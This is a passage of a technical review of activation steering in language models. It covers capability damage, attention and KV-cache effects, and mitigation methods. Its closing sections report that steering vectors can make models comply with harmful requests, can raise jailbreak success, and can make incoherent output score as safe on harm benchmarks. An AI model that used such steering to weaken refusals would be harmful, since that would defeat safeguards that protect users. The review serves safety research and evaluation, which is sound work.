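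A learned steering vector is the difference between averages of real activations, so a random vector should take activations out of their usual range at least as quickly. If distance from ordinary activations causes the damage, rather than the meaning of the direction, random vectors of equal length should do at least as much harm as learned ones. If they do much less harm, the direction matters, though perhaps only because later layers amplify learned directions more.

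Raj's random controls measured the target behaviour, not capability, so they don't answer this question. They covered the 109 different nonzero settings chosen under Raj's capability budgets. The learned vectors shifted the behaviour by an average of 12.4 percentage points in the intended direction, while random vectors of equal length shifted it by 0.1. Another control used random vectors scaled to change the model's predictions on unrelated prompts as much as the learned vector did. Their average effect was also close to zero, so general disruption doesn't produce the intended change in behaviour.

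Luo, Liang and Xuan used the same kind of scaling but got a different result. Their random vectors produced 26.5% of the learned vector's effect on sycophancy. Part of the difference may arise because Raj averages results from steering toward less sycophancy and toward more. If any disturbance made a model less sycophantic, it would count as a success in the first case and a failure in the second, and the two would largely cancel out. Luo, Liang and Xuan steered in only one direction, so this cancellation could not occur in their results.

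They also found a problem with another of Raj's controls, which builds a vector from the same examples after randomly swapping the labels in each pair. Swapping should destroy the vector's meaning, but a quarter of the swapped vectors in their experiment had a cosine similarity above 0.5 with the original. The differences between paired examples share a large component. Random swaps shorten that component without removing it, and rescaling the vector to full length restores much of it. Adding more pairs doesn't help, because the shared component and the rest of the vector shrink at the same rate.

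Experiments that measured damage directly give mixed results. In *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models*, Hsu, Beaglehole and colleagues (2026) steered models towards one task and tested them on 11. When the target was step-by-step reasoning on GSM8K, learned directions did less damage to the other tasks than random ones. For two other targets, refusing toxic requests and complying with harmful ones, the result depended on the model. But they tuned the strength separately for each direction, so the comparison shows the damage at each direction's tuned strength rather than at equal vector length. The lengths may differ because a random direction may need a longer vector to have any useful effect.

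*From Geometry to Behavior* (2026) compares random and learned vectors of matching length. Random vectors in Gemma 2 9B left the overall score of the answers unchanged up to α = 2. A learned vector for using analogies raised the score at α = 1 without reducing fluency, so these strengths were probably too low to reveal a difference in damage. In *Beyond Forgetting*, by contrast, adding a random vector lowered MMLU scores about as much as adding one for truthfulness. This favours the off-distribution explanation, but the evidence comes from retrained models rather than steering at run time.

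Within each of Raj's four models, relative strength alone ranked the settings fairly well by how much they worsened text prediction, across vectors for refusal, sycophancy and short-term rewards. The rank correlations ranged from 0.56 in Llama 2 to 0.91 in Llama 3.1, even though Raj's budgets had already limited the strength of the most harmful vectors. If entanglement caused most of the damage, strength alone should have ranked the settings less well, because equally strong vectors for different behaviours would overlap with different features and often do quite different amounts of harm. For GSM8K the correlations were only about 0.5, which leaves more room for the direction to matter, unless noise from the small sample explains the lower figures.

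## How does the damage spread through attention and across a long answer?

An intervention can damage later tokens in two ways. It alters the stored keys and values that attention uses when the model processes later tokens, and it changes the words the model writes, which become part of its input. Steering that acts directly on attention can make a model overlook facts in the prompt. Over a long answer, though, the changed words probably spread more of the damage than the stored keys and values do.

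### How a vector shifts attention

An attention head gives token j the score s_j = q·k_j/√d, where q is the current token's query, k_j is token j's key and d is the number of entries in each. Softmax then turns the scores into weights. Some methods steer only the queries, which makes the effect on attention easy to calculate. Adding αv to the query has this effect on the scores and on the ratio of any two weights:

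(q + αv)·k_j/√d = s_j + αv·k_j/√d

new w_i/w_j = old w_i/w_j × exp(αv·(k_i − k_j)/√d)

If v·k is the same for every token, all the scores rise equally and the attention weights don't change. *DISCO* (2025), the source of query steering, proves that adding the same vector to every key doesn't change the weights either, because it raises all of a query's scores by the same amount.

Suppose a head gives most of its weight to one token, and steering lowers that token's score relative to all the others:

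| Fall in relative score | Weight, starting from 80% | Weight, starting from 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 97% |
| 2 | 35% | 93% |
| 4 | 7% | 64% |

When an attention head gives one token much more weight than the others, a small change to the activations barely alters its attention weights but a large one can alter them substantially, which is another reason weak steering may do little harm.

### Losing the important tokens

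In *Don't Lose Focus*, Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026) measured these shifts in Llama 3.1 8B. For each head, they found the smallest set of tokens that together received 80% of its attention. In texts averaging about 250 tokens, this set had fewer than 30.

They then steered the queries in every head at every layer. With a vector for power-seeking at a strength of 4, the important tokens lost at least 10 percentage points of attention in 31% of cases and at least 25 points in 10% of cases. Each case is one head at one step of the answer. Large losses became more common as the strength increased.

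The model's mistakes fit this pattern. In one GSM8K question, a pizza delivery costs $15 and the task is to find the total with a tip. The steered model replied that it couldn't solve the problem because the cost of the pizza was missing. On 100 GSM8K questions at a strength of 5, accuracy fell from 75% to 53%. The steered model wrongly claimed that information was missing in 11 answers, and the unsteered model never did. These answers can explain at most half of the 22-point loss, so the rest must come from other kinds of mistake.

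Luo and colleagues first tried to keep attention from moving at all by removing the directions along which keys vary most. Removing directions that accounted for only 20% of the variation preserved benchmark scores but largely eliminated the steering effect. This makes sense because query steering can act only by moving attention.

The SKOP method stops steering from causing harmful shifts of attention between important tokens and the rest, while still letting attention move among the important tokens. It removes from the steering vector the directions that most distinguish the keys of important tokens from the other keys, but only in the 20% of heads where steering would shift attention most. This reduced the performance loss on unrelated benchmarks by a factor of 5 to 7 and kept over 95% of the steering effect.

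They steered only those heads and tested the two parts of the vector separately to see which one did the harm. They steered for truthfulness and measured capability as the average score on HellaSwag and GSM8K.

| Vector used | Truthfulness score | Capability | Cases where important tokens lost at least 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.1 | 72.9 | – |
| Whole vector | 54.5 | 43.8 | 48% |
| Part that SKOP keeps | 53.5 | 66.9 | 12% |
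| Part that SKOP removes | 47.8 | 54.5 | 33% |
| Removed part, scaled to the length of the kept part | 52.3 | 28.2 | 57% |

The part of the steering vector that SKOP keeps produced most of the benefit with about a fifth of the damage. At equal length, the part it removes did far more harm than the part it keeps, so SKOP doesn't work just by shortening the vector. Query steering acts only through attention, so the damage in these experiments had to begin there. The comparison shows that most of it comes from moving attention away from the important tokens.

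A long prompt seems to make the problem worse. Luo and colleagues asked the model to find a fact hidden in irrelevant text while they steered it to put its answer in quotation marks. At 1,000 tokens, query steering hardly affected accuracy. At 16,000 tokens, accuracy was 98% without steering, 73% with query steering and 88% with SKOP. Longer texts contain more irrelevant tokens that compete for attention. This result comes from only one model and one formatting task.

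### When steering changes the whole residual stream

The derivation above covers only query steering. A vector added to the residual stream also changes the keys, the values and the input to the feed-forward blocks, so its effect on attention is harder to isolate.

The normalization layer may flatten attention as well. Adding a perpendicular vector as long as the activation shrinks the original content to 71% of its size after rescaling. This happens in both queries and keys, so the part of each score that depends on the original content falls to about half (0.71 × 0.71). If a head gives one token 80% of its attention and divides the rest equally among 200 others, halving the difference in scores would reduce the 80% to about 12%. This calculation ignores what the vector itself adds to the scores, which could make attention more even or concentrate it somewhere else.

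In *Towards Steering without Sacrifice*, Bao, Li and colleagues (2026) steered Gemma 2 2B towards mentioning dates and publication details while it answered "How can I make a cake?" In the layer after the steered one, three of the eight heads almost stopped attending to the words of the question, and attention shifted heavily to the first token. Heads often attend to the first token when nothing else is relevant, so these heads may have passed on little information about the request. This example covers only one prompt and one concept.

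Steering the residual stream can change behaviour without changing attention much. In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) steered three models towards or away from refusal while fixing every head's attention weights to those of an unsteered run. This weakened the steering by only 8.8% on average, while freezing the values weakened it by 64%. If lost attention also causes much of the damage in this kind of steering, freezing the attention weights should restore capability with little effect on behaviour. Cheng and colleagues didn't measure capability, so this remains to be tested.

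### What the cache carries forward

A model stores the keys and values of earlier tokens in a key-value cache so that it doesn't have to recompute the whole text for each new token. A steered token's altered keys and values stay in the cache, where the model can use them when it processes every later token. Belitsky, Kopiczko and colleagues (2025) argue in *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* that repeated steering can therefore build up across layers and tokens until a small intervention becomes too strong.

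This build-up is limited because a head's attention weights sum to one, so the head averages the stored values rather than adding them up. If every stored value contains the same shift, the head's output contains that shift once, whether the cache holds 10 tokens or 1,000. When only the answer is steered, the shift may grow at first as steered tokens replace the unsteered prompt in the average, but then it levels off.

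The number of layers also limits how many times the effect can pass from token to token. Information a token receives through attention at layer 15 can change only its later activations, so it can first reach other tokens through attention at layer 16. In a 32-layer model steered at layer 13, a disturbance can pass through the cache at most 19 times before it reaches the output. After that, it can spread only by changing which words the model writes.

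Belitsky and colleagues found little harm from repeated steering in their own comparison. Llama 3.1 8B scored 76.5% on GSM8K with steering at every step and 76.3% without it. But the vector encouraged step-by-step reasoning, which should help on that test, and they tuned the steering strength for each task.

In *VERS*, Vitenko (2026) tested the cache's effect directly. The steering vector discouraged a small reasoning model, Qwen3 1.7B, from doubting its own work. The vector had the same length as the activation it modified (η = 1), but Vitenko added it only at paragraph breaks. To separate the cache's effect from the effect of different words, Vitenko ran the same 789 finished answers through the model with and without steering.

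Immediately after a steered break, steering typically changed the next token's probability by a factor of about 800. For all other tokens, which steering could affect only through the cache, the median probability ratio was 1.00, and 99.1% of the ratios were between 0.8 and 1.2. The probability changed by a factor of more than 10 for only 30 of about 1.9 million tokens.

An earlier version of the method also showed no sign of accumulating damage when the model wrote freely. Steering removed at least 99% of the paragraphs that began with doubt at every position up to the 50th, and repetition fell as the answers went on. A random vector of the same length left the amount of doubt almost unchanged.

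This is good evidence that the effects of strong steering don't have to accumulate in the cache. But paragraph breaks make up only 3% to 5% of the tokens, so most of the stored keys and values came from tokens that weren't steered directly. Vitenko contrasts this result with earlier work in which steering every token made conversations incoherent after a few turns. Running the same test with every token steered would show how much of that incoherence comes from the cache.

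### Damage that the text passes on

Steering can cause problems in a long conversation that don't appear in the first reply. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* describes 20-turn conversations with Qwen3 8B about five concepts, with follow-up questions that relied on earlier turns. Under difference-of-means steering, the share of replies that were both fluent and on the concept fell from 36% to 10%, because the model got stuck in repetition loops. With the paper's own method, the share fell only from 93% to 80%, so steering doesn't always collapse over a long conversation. Instructing the model in the prompt also became less effective, with the share falling from 91% to 71%.

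These results don't separate the effect of the cache from the effect of the text, because a repetitive reply leaves behind both altered activations and repetitive words. Wei, Cayley and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering the Nan-Shan in Typhoon*, provide better evidence about the text alone. For an art installation, they had Llama 3.2 3B continue its own story indefinitely, starting from Joseph Conrad's novella *Typhoon*. A judge model classed 65% of passages as degenerate when the story was steered towards calm or storm at fixed settings, compared with 50% without steering. "Degenerate" passages included those that were incoherent, lost track of the plot or sounded like a chatbot.

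The model then continued contexts of ten passages without any intervention. Its continuations were clean 82% of the time after ten clean passages, but only 28% of the time after ten degenerate ones. Degenerate text can therefore lead to more degenerate text even without steering. Detecting degenerate passages and trying again raised the share of clean continuations in contaminated contexts by 15 percentage points.

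This feedback probably explains many repetition loops. Once steering has filled the context with the same few words, the model tends to continue the pattern. *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference* (2025) also links constant steering to repetition, particularly in multi-step reasoning, and proposes gradually reducing its strength as the answer gets longer.

An answer can also run on without repeating itself. A model ends its answer by choosing a special end token, and steering can make that token less likely. Suppose an answer has 50 natural stopping points. If the model has a 20% chance of stopping at each, it will almost certainly stop at one of them. If steering lowers that chance to 2%, the answer will run past all 50 about 36% of the time.

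Steering in the other direction can produce an empty answer just by making the model output the end token at the first step. This may be why answers in Bhandari and Wade's experiments lengthened gradually but became empty abruptly.

### Why long reasoning suffers more

A multiple-choice question may need only one step, but a worked solution needs many correct steps in a row. Suppose a model would get every step right without steering, and steering adds a 1% chance of a fatal error at each step. The steered model still gets 99% of one-step questions right, but only about 61% (0.99⁵⁰) of 50-step questions.

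If the error rate grows with the square of the strength, as the theory for weak steering suggests, small changes in strength matter much more for long answers:

| Strength | Error per step | Correct after 1 step | After 10 steps | After 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 0.25% | 99.8% | 97.5% | 88.2% |
| Standard | 1% | 99.0% | 90.4% | 60.5% |
| Double | 4% | 96.0% | 66.5% | 13.0% |

Multiple-choice accuracy hardly changes across these strengths, while accuracy on long problems collapses.

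Real losses can be steeper than this. Bao and colleagues steered every token of Qwen2.5 32B, including the prompt, towards concepts unrelated to the questions. On a small version of GSM8K, accuracy was 97% without steering, 82% at half strength, 33% at 80% of full strength and 7% at full strength. If errors were independent and grew with the square of the strength, 82% at half strength would imply about 50% at full strength. On a small version of MMLU, accuracy at the same four settings fell more evenly, from 74% to 63%, 52% and 41%.

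The steeper fall would be partly explained if each error made further errors more likely. The quadratic law may also fail at these strengths, or the steered concept may displace the expected answer format. For example, when the concept came from programming, the models sometimes wrote code that would have calculated the answer but never stated the number, and Bao and colleagues counted this as wrong. Accuracy was much higher, at 78%, when separately trained vectors steered only four prompt tokens. This is consistent with repeated steering adding to the damage, but the different vectors could also explain the gap.

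The calculation is also too pessimistic in one respect, because a model can correct its own mistakes. Vitenko let Qwen3 1.7B reason until its answer stayed the same four times in a row. The model was right 49.4% of the time if it then stopped and wrote up its answer, and 53.2% of the time if it kept reasoning. Steering the extra reasoning kept accuracy almost the same, at 53.0%, with a quarter as many tokens. So on these mostly grade-school problems, the steering removed a lot of unnecessary checking.

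Harder problems need more of those checks. In one passage that Vitenko used to build the vector, the model calculated an area of 624, compared it with the 288 given in the problem, and concluded that its coordinates must be wrong. A vector that reduces doubt can suppress useful checks like this along with the pointless ones. On competition problems, steering lowered accuracy by 3 to 7 points in Qwen3 models of every size tested, from 1.7 to 235 billion parameters. The smallest model also switched into Chinese in 37% of its answers to these problems, even though steering had barely affected its GSM8K score.

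## Can the same change in behaviour be had at a lower cost?

The same change in behaviour can often be had with less damage to general capability. A better-trained vector can produce more of the target behaviour with less damage, and steering only when it is needed avoids most of the loss on ordinary questions. But many methods score well on benchmarks by steering less often, and the text they do steer may be as damaged as before.

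Suppose, for example, that steering lowers accuracy by 10 points wherever it acts, and that 2% of requests need it. A classifier switches steering on for 90% of those requests and for 5% of the others. Steering then acts on 6.7% of all requests, so the average loss across all requests is only 0.67 points. But accuracy still falls by 10 points on the steered requests, and nearly three quarters of those did not need steering.

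To improve the trade-off itself, a method must lose fewer than those 10 points for the same change in behaviour. Generative cleaning, curved paths and SKOP's removal of harmful key directions all seem to do this, while fixed-norm rotation has no clear advantage of its own.

### Steering only when the text calls for it

Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, add a gate that sets the strength separately for each token and layer. With an ordinary steering vector, their method (DSAS) replaces the activation h by

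h + g(h)αv

where g(h) is between 0 and 1. The gate is a small classifier that estimates how much an activation resembles those from toxic text. Its training data are just 32 toxic sentences and 32 neutral ones.

DSAS was compared with other methods under the same limits on capability loss. Perplexity on Wikipedia text could rise by at most 5%, and MMLU accuracy could fall by at most 3%. The table shows how toxic the models' answers to provocative prompts remained.

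| | Qwen2.5 1.5B | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 25.5% | 18.5% | 29.4% |
| Difference of means | 13.7% | 4.5% | 14.2% |
| Difference of means with DSAS | 8.6% | 3.5% | 9.8% |
| CAST | 11.5% | 14.1% | 11.1% |
| MERA | 13.2% | 4.6% | 15.3% |
| AlphaSteer | 11.4% | 6.9% | 16.3% |

The gate helped in all three models, but conditional steering isn't always better than steering everything. CAST, which makes one yes-or-no decision per input, left three times as much toxicity in Gemma as the ungated vector did.

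The limit on capability loss applies only to Wikipedia text and MMLU questions, where the gate should be almost closed. A toxicity classifier scored the steered answers, and it would probably count harmless nonsense as a success. In a demonstration that steered a model away from bananas, a gated vector turned a story about a monkey into a sentence about living in a numbered text file. Another steering method with the same gate produced coherent text about the monkey eating cheese. On an unrelated fairy tale, the gated versions kept writing about the old man in the story, while the ungated ones drifted into computer code.

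In *Steering Without Side Effects*, Stickland, Lyzhov and colleagues (2024) had earlier tried a simpler version that steered Llama 2 7B Chat only when a classifier marked the prompt as unsafe. They measured capability with MT-Bench, a set of 80 multi-turn questions that GPT-4 scores out of 10. One classifier, Llama Guard 2, marked every MT-Bench question as safe, so the benchmark measured only the unsteered model. Another classifier, which used the model's activations and needed less compute, wrongly marked 20% of the questions as unsafe.

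These results say little about why steering does damage, because every explanation predicts that an unsteered token stays unharmed.

### Tokens below a threshold

*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (Herbster et al.) steers a token only if its component along the steering direction is below a threshold. The threshold is the decision boundary of a classifier trained on honest and dishonest answers, or on compassionate and dismissive ones. One method moves every token below the threshold to a fixed target. The other reflects the token across the threshold, so a token just below it moves very little.

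Suppose the threshold is 10 and the target is 30. Two tokens with components of 9 and 2 both move to 30 under the target method, which takes pushes of 21 and 28. A plain reflection moves them to 11 and 18, with pushes of 2 and 16. (In practice, Herbster and colleagues multiply the reflection's push by up to 4.)

Researchers tested Llama 3.3 70B with system prompts that told it to hide its failures or to be dismissive. A judge model scored honesty and compassion out of 100.

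| | Honesty | MMLU under honesty steering | Compassion | MMLU under compassion steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 24 | 82.2% | 25 | 82.2% |
| Same push for every token | 75 | about 69% | 78 | about 75% |
| Move to target | 77 | 65.8% | 75 | 78.3% |
| Reflect | 62 | 78.9% | 71 | 82.1% |

The 16-point loss under honesty steering came from moving tokens that needed no correction. The classifier had learned to separate honest answers from dishonest ones, but many tokens in harmless questions are neither. In Llama, such tokens fell near or below the threshold, so the target method moved them too. It moved them far because the target lay 36 standard deviations above the average for honest answers, though this is less extreme for single tokens, which vary more than whole answers. The same method preserved capability in Qwen3.6 27B. DSAS should be less likely to move such tokens unnecessarily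 because its gate learns from neutral text.

In both halves of the table, the methods that changed behaviour more also lost more on MMLU, so the table doesn't show a better trade-off. On a separate honesty test called MASK, with the same settings, the uniform push raised the model's score from 53.6% to 77.1% and reflection raised it to 75.5%. Reflection therefore gained nearly as much honesty with about a quarter of the MMLU loss.

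Replies also stayed less repetitive under reflection when the model needed steering throughout a conversation. Over ten turns of compassion steering, the share of repeated four-token sequences within a reply rose from about 4% to 18% under the uniform push but stayed stable under reflection. Some of that difference may be because reflection steered the model less strongly.

Steering only the answer worked less well. It cut the target method's honesty score from 77 to 42 and improved coherence by only 2 points. Much of the benefit seems to come from weakening the harmful instruction while the model reads it.

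The honesty result fits the off-distribution explanation, because the harmless tokens ended up with extreme values. Entanglement could also explain it if the honesty direction overlaps with directions that MMLU answers depend on.

### Capping

A gentler option is to raise a low component only as far as the threshold. In the example above, the tokens at 9 and 2 would both move to 10, with pushes of 1 and 8. Lu and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, call this activation capping and compute it as

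h − v · min(h·v − τ, 0)

where τ is the threshold. Their direction v points from activations recorded while the model plays other characters to activations from its default assistant persona. They set τ at the 25th percentile of the components in a large sample of both kinds of answer, which is about average for the default assistant.

Lu and colleagues capped activations on every token, in 8 layers of Qwen3 32B and 16 layers of Llama 3.3 70B. Harmful answers to jailbreaks that assign the model a persona fell by nearly 60%. Performance held up on four benchmarks, which covered knowledge, instruction following, emotional intelligence and math (1,000 GSM8K problems). These figures are probably somewhat optimistic, because the researchers used these same tests to choose the layers and threshold. Before capping, the jailbreaks succeeded 65% to 89% of the time, so many would still work.

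The threshold is near the assistant's average, so capping probably changed many tokens in ordinary benchmark answers, but only slightly. This suggests that editing many tokens at many layers does little harm if the edited values stay within the usual range. But the quadratic law also predicts little harm from small pushes, so we can't tell from capping which explanation is right.

The usual range in English may not apply to other languages. Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, measured the default assistant's activations in Qwen3 32B in 31 languages. English was the only language whose average was above the English threshold. The cap would therefore alter typical replies in all 30 other languages, with the largest shifts in languages with little training text. Yoo and colleagues didn't measure whether this lowers capability,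 but it should be checked because Yang and colleagues found much larger fluency losses outside English.

### Training the model to tolerate a push

Stickland and colleagues also tried to reduce the damage in text that does get steered. Their method, KL-then-steer, fine-tunes the model while adding random steering vectors of varying strength. On ordinary questions, it trains the steered model to match the predictions of the original, unsteered one by minimising

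KL(retrained model with vector ‖ original model without vector)

averaged over vectors and questions. They then steered the retrained model against harmful requests as usual. The table includes an attack that writes the first 50 tokens of a harmful answer and lets the model continue.

| Llama 2 7B Chat | Jailbreaks that succeed | Prewritten openings that succeed | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 20.3% | 92% | 6.53 |
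| Steered at 0.5 | 19.3% | 86% | 6.05 |
| Retrained, steered at 0.5 | 17.7% | 88% | 6.43 |
| Steered at 0.75 | 17.6% | 74% | 4.67 |
| Retrained, steered at 0.75 | 17.6% | 74% | 5.17 |
| Fine-tuned for safety, unsteered | 14.3% | 78% | 6.43 |
| Cautious system prompt, unsteered | 11.6% | 90% | 3.54 |

At a steering strength of 0.75, retraining improved the trade-off by raising the MT-Bench score half a point while leaving both attack rates unchanged. But the model still scored 1.36 points below the unmodified one. At 0.5, retraining removed most of the loss, though steering had achieved little at that strength.

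The recovery suggests that moderate steering doesn't destroy the information a model needs to answer well, since retraining couldn't have restored information that was gone. This fits the idea that the later layers weren't trained on steered activations. However, the training also rewarded the model for ignoring the vector on ordinary questions, so the model may have learned to cancel the vector except on unusual prompts such as jailbreaks. That would reduce the damage whatever its original cause.

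### Training a better vector

The same kind of addition does less harm with a better vector. Xu and colleagues train vectors with an objective called SPLIT, using the same kind of paired answers as in their utility measure. If L₊ and L₋ are the model's cross-entropies on the answers with and without the target concept, SPLIT minimises

λ₊L₊ + λ₋L₋ + γ · max(0, θ − (L₋ − L₊))

where λ₊, λ₋ and γ are weights. The first two terms keep both answers likely, including the one that lacks the concept, because both are sensible replies. The last term penalises the vector until the model prefers the concept by a margin θ.

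The table gives results for ten everyday concepts. Both scores run from 0 to 2, and the combined score also counts relevance and fluency. RePS is an earlier objective based on preferences.

| Vector | Gemma 2 9B: concept | Gemma 2 9B: combined | Qwen2.5 7B: concept | Qwen2.5 7B: combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 1.16 | 1.06 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Standard training | 1.70 | 1.45 | 1.58 | 1.58 |
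| RePS | 1.70 | 1.56 | 1.74 | 1.64 |
| SPLIT | 1.85 | 1.65 | 1.81 | 1.65 |

Training the vector helped far more than choosing between the two best objectives. SPLIT led RePS by only 0.01 on Qwen, and RePS was slightly ahead on Gemma when Xu and colleagues used the objectives to train weight changes instead of vectors. The scores also don't cover knowledge or mathematics, where some loss of capability may remain.

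Much of the damage from a difference-of-means vector is therefore not needed to change the behaviour. This is good evidence that the vector's direction matters, and it agrees with Azizi and colleagues' finding that removing a small part of a vector can improve it. A trained vector might also get the same effect with a smaller push, which would keep the activations closer to their usual range.

### Steering during training

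Developers can also avoid altering activations during use by steering the model only during training. The 2025 persona-vectors method starts from a written description of a trait such as sycophancy, generates answers with and without the trait, and builds a difference-of-means vector from them. Developers can subtract this vector during use to suppress the trait. In preventative steering, they instead add the vector while fine-tuning the model on data that could teach it the trait, then remove the vector before anyone uses the model.

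*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that when the vector adds the unwanted trait, it already moves the activations in the direction that fits the data, so the weights don't have to learn that change.

Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, tested preventative steering on three models of 7 to 14 billion parameters, which they fine-tuned on sycophantic or hallucinated answers. As they raised the steering strength, MMLU scores varied by at most 2.1 points and coherence didn't fall. But steering only partly suppressed the traits. Without it, the fine-tuned models scored 89% to 100% for the trait. At the highest strength, they still scored 28% to 76% for sycophancy and 70% to 95% for hallucination.

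The hallucination vector changed refusal more than it changed hallucination. In Qwen2.5 7B, the share of harmful requests that succeeded fell from 72% to 4%, an unintended improvement. Fine-tuning on hallucinated answers had probably weakened refusal, so the vector may have prevented some of that weakening. For sycophancy, the safety tests gave conflicting results on whether the models had become safer.

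So entanglement can affect a model even when no vector is added at inference, and it need not lower MMLU scores. This fits the view that altered activations cause much of the capability loss, while entanglement causes many of the side effects on behaviour. The evidence is incomplete, however, because MMLU can miss damage to long reasoning.

Steering during training can even raise capability. Chen, Vyas and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Vectors as a Training Signal in LLM Post-Training*, used vectors that pointed from a model's own answers towards reference answers. Across three Qwen models and four tasks, gently rotating activations along these vectors during fine-tuning improved accuracy over plain fine-tuning in 11 of 12 cases. For example, Qwen2.5 7B scored 80.2% on GSM8K instead of 76.9%. Random noise lowered accuracy in a smaller model, so the direction mattered. Adding a vector again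 at inference removed the gain. This counts against the simplest off-distribution explanation, because the later layers had already been trained on steered activations. But the best training vectors depended on each question's reference answer, which isn't available at inference, so the activations may still have been unfamiliar.

Training can have a large advantage over steering at inference time when the task is complicated. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) describes a model with a hidden habit of switching into French. Training with the habit's direction got the model to describe the habit clearly on 89% of prompts, compared with 8% for the best steering at inference time. When the steering was too strong, the model spoke French instead of describing the habit.

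However, moving the intervention into training doesn't remove the trade-off. *Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026) compared preventative steering with several other training methods in nine experiments. Each dataset taught a wanted trait, such as answering in French, together with an unwanted one, such as giving harmful advice. Methods that suppressed the unwanted trait more strongly often kept less of the wanted one. The confidence intervals were too wide to show which method was best.

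### Prompting and fine-tuning at equal effect

A fair comparison holds the change in behaviour fixed. In Stickland and colleagues' experiments, safety fine-tuning nearly matched the strongest steering on prewritten openings and did better on jailbreaks. It lost 0.1 points on MT-Bench, while steering lost 1.86, or 1.36 after retraining. The cautious system prompt did worse than either because it made the model refuse too many harmless requests. These results make steering look weaker than it now is, because they come from an old model and a difference-of-means vector.

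With current training objectives, steering vectors can match fine-tuning. When Xu and colleagues used SPLIT on Gemma 2 9B, the concept scores were 1.85 for a vector, 1.85 for a local weight edit and 1.78 for LoRA. Their combined scores were 1.65, 1.62 and 1.64, respectively. On Qwen2.5 7B, the vector again did about as well as LoRA, but the local edit did worse. Fine-tuning is therefore not automatically better when the effect is equal, at least for concept, relevance and fluency.

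Prompting is still hard to beat for adding a concept, as Yang and colleagues found. But it can't replace steering when the prompt itself is the problem, as with the system prompts containing instructions for Llama to hide its failures.

Herbster and colleagues acknowledge work from 2025 in which prompting or fine-tuning did better than steering, and they blame poor training data and badly chosen layers for much of the gap. Their target method cut dishonest answers on MASK by about 60%, compared with 15% in one of those earlier studies, but on Llama the settings that achieved this also lowered the MMLU score by 16 points. Reflection cut dishonest answers by about 47% and lowered the MMLU score by 3 points.

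## Does stronger control make a model safer?

Stronger control does not reliably make a model safer. A strong enough intervention will stop a model from giving harmful answers, but only because it stops the model from giving any sensible answers, and many safety scores don't distinguish a safe model from an incoherent one. Even moderate steering can weaken a model's refusals when the vector was built for another purpose.

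### When broken text scores as safe

In *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026) steered Qwen3.5 27B with a vector that makes it comply with harmful requests. They gave it 313 such requests at each of five steering strengths and used judge models to score the answers for harm and coherence.

The number of answers that were both harmful and coherent rose from 1 at a strength of 1 to 27 at 2 and 117 at 2.5. It then fell to 40 at a strength of 3 and to zero at 5. Someone who saw only these counts might take the strongest setting for one of the safest. The full breakdown looks quite different:

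| Strength | Coherent and harmful | Coherent and not harmful | Incoherent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 312 | 0 |
| 3 | 40 | 23 | 250 |
| 5 | 0 | 4 | 309 |

At a strength of 3, only 20% of the answers were coherent, and nearly two thirds of those were harmful. At 5, about 1% were coherent. Some outputs were just repeated formatting markers. Cao and colleagues warn against taking the decline in harmful answers as a sign that the model is behaving safely again.

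The collapse would probably come at a different strength in other layers. This test steered the first 16 of the model's 64 layers. When Cao and colleagues steered four layers further up at a strength of 3, between a quarter and a third of the answers were coherent and harmful.

A common way of scoring harm makes the mistake easy. The requests came from a benchmark called StrongREJECT, which scores each answer as

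(1 − r)(c + u − 2) / 8

where r is 1 if the model refused and 0 if it didn't, and c and u rate from 1 to 5 how convincing and how specific the answer is. A refusal scores zero because r is 1. Gibberish isn't a refusal, but it gets the lowest rating on both scales, so it scores zero too. The average therefore falls whether the model refuses more often or just writes worse.

If developers steer for safety by raising the strength until harmful answers disappear, they can end up with a model that passes only because it no longer writes coherently. A safety score therefore needs a coherence score for the same answers. For example, one of Cao and colleagues' control vectors, made from harmless training data, produced no harmful answers, and all 313 answers were coherent, so incoherence doesn't explain the result.

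Counting only the coherent answers is a partial solution, because at a strength of 5 it would leave only four answers, and the requests that still get a coherent reply may not be typical. Reporting all three counts is clearer.

### Safeguards that weaken by accident

Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, tested vectors meant to control traits such as sycophancy, openness and hallucination rather than refusal. They steered six models of 3 to 32 billion parameters and sent each one 100 harmful requests, both plain and with two simple jailbreaks.

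On plain requests, steering typically changed the share of harmful answers by less than 15 percentage points. With a jailbreak, steering some traits raised it by more than 30 points. The largest changes in jailbreak success were a 57-point increase and a 50-point decrease. Steering Qwen2.5 14B towards self-awareness raised the success rate of plain requests from 4% to 42%, and adding a jailbreak brought it to 80%.

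A trait's meaning was a poor predictor of how its steering vector affected jailbreaks. Vectors for sycophancy and openness generally made jailbreaks more successful, as one might guess, but so did the vector for self-awareness, while one for coordinating with other AI systems made them less successful. A vector's overlap with refusal was a much better predictor. Li and colleagues found a direction that controls refusal in each model and measured its cosine with every steering vector. For one of the jailbreaks, the correlation between this cosine and the vector's effect on jailbreak success was between −0.92 and −0.95 in five of the models, but the smallest model showed no clear relation.

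Raj found a far weaker link between cosine and side effects. One likely reason is that Li and colleagues chose their refusal direction by testing how well each candidate controlled refusal, so they knew the model used it.

Yet when Li and colleagues removed the overlapping part from the vectors, the effect on jailbreaks shrank by only about 15% to 25% in the five larger models. They suggest that refusal depends on several directions, or that later layers rebuild the removed part. The cosine may therefore be more useful for identifying risky vectors than for locating the harmful part. *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) also concludes that removing a single known direction isn't enough, but reports that the part of a vector that weakens safety can be separated from the part that produces the intended behaviour.

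Overlap with refusal may not be the only cause. Korznikov and colleagues (2025), cited by Cao and colleagues, reported that even random vectors can make a model comply with harmful requests.

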